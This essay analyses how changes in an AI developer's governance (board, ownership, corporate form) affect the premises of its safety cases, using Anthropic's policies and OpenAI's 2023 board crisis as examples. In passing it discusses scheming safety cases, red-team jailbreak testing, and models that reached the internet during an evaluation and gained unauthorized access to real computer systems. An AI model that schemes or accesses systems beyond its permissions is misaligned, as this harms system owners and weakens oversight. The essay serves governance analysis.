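# When changes in an AI developer's board, ownership or corporate form should reopen its safety arguments

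## What is a safety argument, and who controls the company that makes it?

A safety argument uses evidence and premises to support the claim that an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make these arguments when they decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. Most of the reasoning concerns what the model can do, how it answers harmful requests and how well its filters catch them. Some of it concerns the company. A developer may assume that it will keep the filters running for as long as customers use the model, or that its board of directors can stop a release. These assumptions are governance premises, which hold only if the developer is controlled or managed in a certain way. A new board, owner or legal form can weaken a governance premise, strengthen it or leave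 it unchanged.

A safety case is a safety argument written out in full, with its evidence, so that other people can review it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not push companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. The paper also reports that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do, and some critics say they give a false sense of assurance.

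### Claim, evidence, premise and context

The UK Ministry of Defence's standard definition of a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies this definition to the misuse of AI. The application and environment include who can use the system, how they access it, and which safeguards are running. A safety case for a chatbot behind a paid account therefore provides little evidence that the same chatbot is safe once anyone can download it.

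*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example in which a hypothetical developer wants to offer an AI assistant that, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filters inputs and outputs, checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts and pays for reports of jailbreaks (tricks that get past the safeguards). The developer's main claim, supported by three others, is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold, T.

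| Claim | What the developer offers in support |
|---|---|
| The assistant can push risk above T only by helping novices along one particular pathway | Experts' assessment of tests for dangerous capabilities |
| If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, risk along that pathway stays below T | Attempts to break the safeguards, a numerical model of risk, and the procedures themselves |
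| The safeguards will stay in place, or improve, for as long as the assistant is in use | The developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them |

The evidence for the second claim comes mainly from a red team, a group that the developer pays to get around its safeguards. The developer records how long each member needs to get harmful requests answered, and feeds the times into a formula for expected harm:

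R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here, a is the expected number of attempts in a year, D is the expected damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after an amount of work t, and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The more time an attacker spends evading safeguards, the lower p(t) is for the same total effort. The developer calculates R with the safeguarded assistant available, subtracts R with no assistant, and compares the difference with T.

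The red team's times are evidence. The argument also relies on the premise that the red team is more skilled on average than a real novice attacker. If that premise is false, the times are too long and the developer has underestimated the risk. The third claim in the table is also a premise of the whole argument, since the second claim begins with "if the safeguards stay in place".

### Who writes, reviews and acts on a safety case

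In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator, uses it to decide. The reviewer treats the system as unsafe until the case gives convincing reasons to think otherwise, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

Developers also publish safety frameworks, policies that link dangerous capabilities to the safeguards and decisions they require. Unlike a safety case, which covers one system, a framework covers all of a developer's most advanced models. Frameworks often name who makes the decisions. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group was to evaluate models and report to the company's leadership and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Under Anthropic's plan, high-risk cases went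 to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with power over board seats. At Google DeepMind, internal councils were to approve response plans. In all three plans, the final decision lay with bodies that a change in the company could alter or abolish.

Outside review is possible but slow. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing a published case for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind had argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The reviewers could not tell whether anyone had used the case in deciding to deploy the model or whether it was only research. This matters because people who don't know which decision rests on a case won't know what to do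 when the case fails.

### What it means to reopen one

Reopening a safety argument means checking again whether it holds. Engineers already expect to do this when the system changes. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists changes that may invalidate earlier evidence: model updates, retraining, new data, changes to the surrounding software and connections to new tools. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises the AI alignment literature for leaving out upkeep over a system's life. It suggests that this omission may have led some critics to see a safety case as something a developer completes once, after which testing can stop.

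Suppose that someone publishes a new jailbreak for the assistant in the example. The developer reopens the argument, and the check can end in one of three ways:

- Confirmation. The red team tries the new method, finds that it saves attackers hardly any time, and the claim stands on fresher evidence.
- Revision. The method works from anonymous accounts but fails where the developer has verified the customer. The developer withdraws anonymous access and narrows its claim to verified customers.
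- Suspended reliance. The developer cannot yet tell how much the method helps. Until it can, nobody may cite the argument as a reason to keep the assistant available.

While a safety argument is suspended, it cannot justify a decision, so the decision-maker must find another justification or restrict the model. Suspension is not a finding that the model is dangerous. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an example company, RobotCorp, makes a safety claim that lasts three months. If RobotCorp moves to a new version of the underlying model within that time, it must revalidate the updated system before the system can merge code again.

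RobotCorp's rule sets a trigger, which is an event that obliges someone to reopen the argument under a rule set in advance. Buhl and colleagues include another trigger in their sketch of a safety case. The sketch allows for the improvement expected over a year from better prompting and supporting software, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model has improved by that much.

### Directors, shareholders and share classes

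OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated in the US state of Delaware, whose law determines much of who may decide what. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under its board's direction, unless the law or the company's charter (its certificate of incorporation) provides otherwise. Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way* explains that the board sets long-term strategy and hires and fires the executives. Courts will generally not second-guess a decision that directors make with care and in good faith, provided that most of them have no conflict of interest. Delaying a model for safety reasons would ordinarily be such a business decision.

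Shareholders elect a company's directors rather than running the company themselves. Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* provides for annual elections, normally with one vote per share. Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, and they must consent to some major transactions. They also vote on most changes to the charter, but only the board can propose one. According to the law textbook Open Casebook, this means nobody can amend the charter against the will of either the board or the holders of a majority of the stock.

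An investor can supply a large part of a company's money and have no say in who sits on its board, because shares need not carry votes. The Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter lets a company issue several classes of shares with full voting power, limited voting power or none. At Fox Corporation, for example, Class B shares carry one vote each, while Class A shares carry none except where the charter or the law provides for one, according to an opinion from the Delaware Courts.

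Share classes also let a nonprofit or the trustees of a trust choose directors, whoever owns the rest of the company. A charter can give the class they hold the right to elect one or more directors, and then only holders of that class can vote to remove those directors without cause. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the operating company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors.

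How secure such a right is depends on the charter. Under Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, an amendment that harms the special rights of a class needs a majority of that class as well as a majority of the voting stock. If the charter requires a larger vote for some action, removing that requirement takes the same larger vote. These rules and the company's documents determine a body's formal power, which is what it may do, but not its effective power, which is what it can do when executives, staff or investors resist.

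### What a public benefit corporation adds

A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of a PBC to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Directors of a PBC that names safe AI as its benefit therefore have a stronger legal basis for turning down profit for safety.

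The duty is hard to enforce. A director meets it by making an informed and disinterested decision, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve of that decision. Directors owe no duty to the people the benefit is meant for, so users and members of the public cannot sue to enforce the duty. Only shareholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. Open Casebook notes that a shareholder who sues on behalf of an ordinary corporation faces no such minimum.

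If an AI developer were an unlisted PBC worth $100 billion, plaintiffs would need about $2 billion of its stock to sue the directors over the company's purpose, but only $2 million after a listing. Selling shares to the public may increase the pressure for profit, but it would also let far more people bring such a suit. The company must report to its shareholders on that purpose at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it.

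### Three kinds of governance change

A governance change is a change in a developer's board, ownership or corporate form, including a change to the rules that allocate control. OpenAI's board changed in November 2023, after the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him then left the board. DeepMind, a London laboratory, changed ownership in 2014, when Google bought it. OpenAI changed its corporate form in 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation.

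One event can combine several of these, since a buyer often replaces the board. Control can also shift without anyone resigning or selling a share, as when shareholders amend a charter so that a trust elects two directors instead of three.

### Why the argument might fail when the model has not changed

The day after any of these events, the model has the same weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and the same filters, and every test result is as accurate as it was. It is therefore fair to ask why anyone should review the safety argument. If new owners later switch off a filter, that technical change would reopen the argument under rules that engineers already accept.

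The example from Clymer and colleagues shows a problem with this reply. The example's third claim is a prediction that the safeguards will stay in place. The judgement about outsiders does not cover the developer, which can remove its own safeguards at any time. The case offers only the developer's commitments as assurance that it won't, and the people who control the developer can change those commitments.

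The second claim has a similar weakness because it assumes that the developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month, if necessary by restricting access to its own product. In a simulation with example settings, Clymer and colleagues found that risk crossed the threshold three months after a jailbreak completely defeated the safeguards, so a one-month response would be quick enough. A company with an identical model that took four months, perhaps because its new directors were reluctant to cut off paying customers, would respond too late.

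Waiting for a technical sign of trouble also works only if someone is looking for it. In the example, the developer pays for the red team that keeps testing the safeguards after release, so the same budget decision could weaken both the safeguards and the testing that would reveal the problem. Barrett and colleagues argue that capability tests describe a model at one moment and cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm unless there is also assurance about the organisation and its processes. They cite aviation, car-making, nuclear power and medical devices as industries that never treat product tests as sufficient.

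A governance change can also strengthen a safety argument, even if the model stays the same. If a reorganisation gave an independent committee the right to insist that the filters stay on, for example, the third claim would rest on more than the developer's word. The effect of a change depends on which premises the argument uses. Seven premises depend on who controls the developer, and safeguards staying in place is only one of them.

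## Which premises of an AI safety argument depend on who controls the developer?

Which premises depend on who controls the developer varies with why the developer thinks its model is safe. Buhl and colleagues describe several possible reasons. One is that the model can't cause serious harm even if it tries. They call this an inability argument, following *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and others. If the model can cause such harm, the developer may argue that safeguards prevent the harm, or that the model will not use its abilities that way.

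A change of owner hardly affects an argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability. A model that cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen still can't after a sale, unless the new owner trains it further or connects it to new tools. An argument from safeguards depends much more on who owns the developer, because somebody has to keep the safeguards running. An argument about the model's inclinations still holds on the day of a sale, but whoever controls training can change those inclinations later.

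In their sketch of a safety case for a typical 2024 model, Buhl and colleagues argued only that the model lacked dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gives several kinds of reasons in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). On misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then claims that it would probably limit the harm if they did misbehave, and describes its monitoring, code review and security for model weights.

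Another of the report's claims is that "risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that this category covers misalignment that humans or AI models engineer on purpose. So the claim is partly about people, including any employees who could tamper with a model's training.

### The seven governance premises

Seven premises about who controls the developer can support an AI safety argument. The list is a working classification and does not come from a technical standard or a company's documents.

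| Premise | Claim it supports | What would make it false | Governance change that could do so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stay in place | The public faces only the risk that testers measured with safeguards on | Someone switches off a filter or exempts a group of users | A new owner wants a cheaper or less restrictive product |
| Someone can halt a release | The developer will stop if the evidence turns bad | The person or body with that power loses it or is afraid to use it | An amended charter moves the power from the board to executives |
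| The decider is independent | The decision to release reflects the risk rather than private gain | The decider profits from releases or answers to people who do | Investors gain seats on the committee that reviews releases |
| Warnings reach the decider | The decider knows what the staff know | Staff fear retaliation, or managers hold reports back | A merger adds layers of management or closes a reporting channel |
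| Safety rules cannot be quietly weakened | The standard that justified this release will still apply later | Someone relaxes a threshold without approval or notice | A new board controls amendments and stops publishing them |
| Safety work stays funded | Testing and repairs will keep up with attackers | The developer cuts the teams that test and repair safeguards | New shareholders demand lower costs |
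| Access to model weights stays restricted | Nobody can run the model without its safeguards | Someone steals, sells or publishes the weights | A buyer gives its own staff access or moves the weights to its own data centres |

A change of control can also strengthen each premise. A buyer with a better security team might make the weights harder to steal. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). That shift in control made it harder for executives to choose a friendly reviewer.

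### What developers have written down

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the safety framework that took effect on July 8, 2026, touches on all seven premises. It covers safeguards, warnings and amendments in fair detail but leaves the independence of decision-makers and the funding of safety work largely implicit.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its protections on models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, machine-learning models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It must follow the safety practices it describes there or report noteworthy departures from them, generally in a later report, so outsiders may learn of a change only after it has taken effect.

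A safeguard can also lapse without any change of control. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Russian-language report *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) attributes the lapse to a setting that Anthropic intended only for employees. The setting disabled both blocking and logging, so ordinary monitoring could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later used another model to screen the conversations and found 1,197 suspicious transcripts, 757 of them from its own teams, but no clear malicious use. It also concluded that other undiscovered problems were now more likely. After a governance change, reviewers should therefore check both that the developer's promise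 to run the filters is still in force and that the filters are running.

**Who approves a release.** Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. They then inform the board and the trust, which must approve only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to proceed. A marginal risk argument compares the danger from Anthropic's models with the danger that other developers' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this approval as an additional commitment for special cases.

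In an ordinary case, then, replacing the directors or trustees would not change who makes the decision, but it could change whether the board would overrule or dismiss an executive who made a bad one. The policy gives the board no explicit veto over an ordinary release, so the board would have to rely on its general authority over the company. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). The announcement is evidence that Anthropic can halt releases when its chief executive agrees, but not that the board could halt one against his wishes.

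**Who reviews the decision.** Anthropic has independence rules for outside reviewers but no matching rule for the two executives who make the decision. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, or family or romantic ties to anyone there. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits important information. A model passes that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI research by AI systems is dramatically speeding up progress. The trust can request a review in other cases.

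Anthropic decides for itself whether it has reached the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a securities filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. The day before, in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model fell short, but called the assessment uncertain. The duty to obtain a review depends on the models that a Risk Report covers, so the filing alone might not trigger that duty.

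An outside review may also depend on the developer's restraint. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, which evaluates AI models. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but different managers might have used that right. METR expects different terms in future, after Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators.

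Anthropic's staff can anonymously report possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose between at least two recipients, the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a director. The board receives quarterly updates, and Anthropic must promptly notify it of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. After a change of directors, the new board could keep all these procedures but ignore the information it receives.

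Version 3.4 also reduced the number of people who can spot an omission in a Risk Report. Anthropic previously shared the unredacted text with all staff with regular clearance, and must now share it with at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth as one reason for limiting the most sensitive details to a smaller group. The change may help protect secrets, but it leaves fewer employees able to raise an informed objection.

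The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to Anthropic's safety policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish each new version by the date it takes effect and record what changed. This guards against unannounced changes that weaken the policy, but the board can still weaken it openly. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished some evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed work. More recently, it withdrew its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

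The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that "the central principle is trust", because Anthropic can change the policy at any time. He is right that readers must trust whoever holds the power to amend it, so replacing the board would change whom they have to trust. But he overlooks the value of public notice, which gives employees and outsiders a chance to object.

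Anthropic's safety arguments rely on future work, so they assume that the company will fund it. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but said it needed to accelerate its work on mitigations to keep risks low. Its policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for overseeing "the allocation of sufficient resources" to implement the policy, but sets no minimum budget. The company also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

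According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal of building an automated system for finding ways past its bioweapon classifiers and met it in October, ahead of a January 2027 target. The goal was to establish the method, and it did not require Anthropic to keep using the method for any set period.

A merger could undermine a safety argument that assumes relatively few employees could steal a model, if it gave many more people access. Anthropic relied partly on this assumption in May 2025, when it decided that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections for models with dangerous capabilities, did not need to stop sophisticated insiders. It also reasoned that, for weapons risks, large numbers of people were more likely to gain access to an unguarded model through a jailbreak than through theft.

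For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that all developers restrict insiders "up to and including the company's CEO". This industry-wide recommendation is not a commitment by Anthropic. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or models.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all included conditions for halting deployment, protection for model weights, some form of accountability and a process for updates. METR also listed OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not xAI, as having conditions for halting development. xAI described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", which leaves its managers free not to use them.

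OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that reached its "High" capability threshold until it had sufficiently minimised the associated risks. Someone has to judge what is sufficient, and the Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approved the threat models (accounts of how an AI system could lead to severe harm) on which the thresholds are based. Whoever appoints the advisory group can therefore influence OpenAI's standards as well as its decisions, without rewriting its safety framework. Whoever appoints Google DeepMind's internal councils has similar influence over its response plans.

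State law makes some of these promises harder to abandon. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework, whoever controls the company. But the developer still writes the framework. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses separate compliance documents for laws such as SB 53. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports a claim by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that its separate framework contains no binding rules on the company's internal use of its models. If Calvin is right, a new board could drop the voluntary policy's rules on internal use without breaching the compliance framework.

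### A worked argument with numbered premises

Suppose that a developer sells access to a model on its own servers and wants to show that novices cannot use it to make a biological weapon. The argument could go as follows:

1. Without safeguards, the model could give a novice significant help in making a biological weapon.
2. With the classifiers running, almost every novice would give up before getting that help.
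3. The classifiers run on every route by which customers, contractors and business partners reach the model.
4. The developer will keep the classifiers running, and will pay people to test and repair them, for as long as it offers the model.
5. If someone finds a serious way past the classifiers, a person with the power to restrict access will hear about it within days.
6. That person will restrict access even if the company loses revenue.
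7. The developer will not relax its definition of a serious problem without board approval and public notice.
8. Nobody outside a small, vetted group can copy the weights.

The conclusion is that the risk from novices will stay below the developer's limit for as long as it offers the model.

If premise 1 were false, the developer could make an inability argument instead of relying on the classifiers, and would not need the other premises. Premise 2 rests on test results, which a change of owner cannot alter. Premises 3 to 8 depend on how people run the company. Premise 3 can be checked today, but the company must keep it true when it adds new routes to the model.

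If a cloud-computing firm bought the developer and offered the model on its own platform, the test results for the classifiers would still be correct, but the classifiers might not run on the new platform, and the buyer's engineers might be able to copy the weights. If investors instead replaced the board and left operations alone, the first thing to check would be whether anyone would still restrict access when doing so reduced revenue.

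A long chain of fairly safe premises can still be weak. Suppose that each of premises 3 to 8 has a 95% chance of remaining true for a year, and that the chances are independent. The probability that all six remain true is:

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If a safety argument depends on six premises, each with an independent 95% chance of holding, there is about a 26% chance that at least one fails. The 95% figure is only an illustration, and independence is unrealistic because one takeover could affect several premises together. If premises tend to fail together, and their individual chances stay the same, it is less likely that any of them fails, but a failure is harder to contain. A developer that switches off a filter can recover quickly if staff raise the alarm and someone acts. It may not recover if the new management has also closed the reporting channel and dismissed the person who could restrict access.

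### Should a safety case hold whoever runs the company?

A critic could agree that the company matters but still object to including premises 3 to 8 in a safety case. A developer's safety framework already covers its general policies, and Buhl and colleagues expect a safety case to show that the system itself is safe enough, not only that its developer followed a good process. If a model is safe only under the developer's present directors, the critic might say, the developer has vouched for those directors rather than shown that the model is safe. Leaving governance out would also stop a developer from using a good reputation to make up for poor test results.

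Contrary to this objection, safeguards depend on the people who run them. In the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch, an AI assistant monitors the model's users and flags suspected violations to a member of staff. The flag reduces risk only if that person reads it and can act on it. Staff can also remove safeguards, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes models that the company deliberately ran without cyber safeguards during evaluations. A misconfigured test environment, run by another organisation, let the models reach the internet, where they gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Staff who can switch off safeguards for a test can also switch them off if a new owner orders it.

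The critic could answer by claiming only that the model is safe enough while the classifiers are running. That claim might well hold under any management. But a board about to offer the model for two years needs to know whether the classifiers will run that long. The developer has to supply evidence about that, either in the safety case or in a document that the decision-maker reads alongside it.

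METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, calls for a full risk assessment when there is a material change to the decision that risk is acceptable "or its underlying assumptions". If that decision relied on a committee's power to restrict access, abolishing the committee would change an underlying assumption, no matter where the developer had recorded it. Keeping technical and governance claims in separate parts of the safety case would still be useful, because a new board would then not be a reason to repeat sound capability tests.

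The objection holds for those tests and for inability arguments in general. New directors cannot give an unchanged model abilities it lacks, although they might influence how carefully the company tests the next one. The objection also holds when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can then run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall it. A safety case for such a release cannot rely on the developer's future conduct, so a later change of board or owner would not be a reason to reopen it.

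## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show about a board's power to stop the company?

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. The directors had the right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last. They were not trying to stop a release, so the crisis is only indirect evidence about whether they could have stopped one.

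OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns to raise money for training larger models, and the nonprofit's board kept control. The mission was supposed to take priority over investors' returns, according to 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which retells parts of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. TIME noted that OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary company, had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. In late 2023 the board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

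### The five days

On November 17, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired, Fortune (2023) reported. The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. It made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The board expected Brockman to stay as president, but he quit the same day.

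Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff then pressed for Altman's return. Many employees held equity and expected to sell some of it to investors in a deal that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The deal was unlikely to go ahead on those terms if OpenAI collapsed. Murati tried to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch.

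On Monday, Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and their colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow Altman there, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed, three days after telling Altman he was fired.

The directors gave in late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024. The board had the same legal powers after the crisis, but most of the people holding them were new.

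### What the directors had been told

More evidence came out in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it. The jury ruled against Musk on May 18, but it was not ruling on Altman's dismissal, so the verdict does not settle which account of November 2023 is right.

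Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single event, CBS News reported. She said the pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. In her account, the process began when Sutskever confided in her. He had been concerned for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner also recalled in an interview that two executives told the board in October 2023 that they could not trust Altman, according to Zeff's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman created a culture of 'psychological abuse'* (2024).

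McCauley's deposition supported Toner's account of how little the two directors trusted Altman, according to a press report that SarkariForms reposted. The report also covered launches that OpenAI made without a safety review or without the board's knowledge. Toner had already given ChatGPT as an example, saying that the directors first learned of its release on Twitter. Marcus transcribed her remarks in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board*.

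Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal group that reviewed models, had examined it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury about the release, and TechCrunch lists it among the red flags that led the board to dismiss Altman. Any safety argument that assumed an internal review before every release would have been wrong about this one, even if the reviews were excellent.

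Murati also testified about a missed safety review. She said Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). She also accused Altman of telling different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). If she is right about the review, even the executive in charge of technology could not rely on what she was told about which safety checks applied. Directors, who were further from the work, would have had less chance of noticing the mistake.

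OpenAI disputes the former directors' account. The Decoder reported that Taylor and Summers replied in 2024 that ChatGPT was a research project, that OpenAI had released the underlying model eight months before ChatGPT, and that nobody could have foreseen ChatGPT's success. At the trial, Altman said he believed he was trustworthy. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI approached safety better than Musk's company xAI did.

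The directors could not judge whether a release was routine if nobody told them about it, though Taylor and Summers may well be right that the release of ChatGPT looked routine at the time. Warnings eventually reached the board after Sutskever and other executives went around Altman. A safety argument that relied on warnings reaching the board would therefore have depended on a few senior people being willing to report their own chief executive.

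Staff may still have reason to hesitate to speak out. In October 2026, three former OpenAI employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, alleged that the company had fired them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this and said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Even if OpenAI is right, colleagues who believe the allegations may keep quiet.

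### Why the right to dismiss was not enough

The directors had the formal power to choose who ran OpenAI. For their choice to last, they also needed employees to work under a new chief executive and Microsoft to keep supplying money and computing power, and they controlled neither. Microsoft was ready to hire the employees as a group, so if the directors had held out, they might have kept legal control of a company with almost no staff.

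Two days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft had delivered only part of the at least $13 billion it had committed to OpenAI. It quoted the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who argued that OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft had given Microsoft a form of control that was not recorded in any governance document. The directors also faced personal pressure. According to Robison (2023), Toner said that a lawyer for the company had warned her that the directors could be breaching their duties if OpenAI collapsed, and she took this as intimidation.

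The outcome also depended on how individuals acted in the first days. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have disintegrated if she had not moved quickly to bring Altman back. 凤凰网科技 reported that Toner said in her deposition that Murati was waiting to see which side would win, without realising that her own choice would decide it. If Toner is right, an interim chief executive who backed the board might have held the company together, but the directors had appointed Murati without making sure that she would back them.

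A board can run into this problem without a nonprofit structure. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced the departure of Jensen Huang, its chief executive of 33 years, and then took him back. Mint's *Why Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia should make Anthropic sit up*, an opinion column, compares the damage to the credibility of Nvidia's board with what happened at OpenAI. The parallel is loose because Nvidia announced Huang's departure without giving a reason.

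OpenAI's board might have been able to halt a release in 2023 even though it could not replace Altman. A delayed model would have affected employees less than the loss of their chief executive. They would have kept their jobs, their colleagues and most of the value of their shares, and many might have accepted a delay of several weeks.

A chief executive who disagreed with a board's order to halt a release could ignore it, or comply and then press for its reversal. Dismissal is the board's last means of enforcing its orders. If everyone knows that the board cannot dismiss the chief executive, a halt works only if the chief executive cooperates. After November 2023, anyone who relied on the OpenAI board's power to halt a release needed evidence that Altman would comply, or that the new directors could replace him if he did not.

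The crisis also matters for the premise that the decision-maker is independent. OpenAI's structure allowed the board to dismiss Altman without regard for the share price, and TIME considered the dismissal possible only because of that structure. Investors and employees with equity then pressed the directors to reverse it, and the board's independence did not protect its decision about whether to reinstate him from that pressure.

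Altman's independence was also in question. Toner has said that Altman presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company and did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. Directors cannot judge how much weight to give a colleague's advice if they don't know about his interests.

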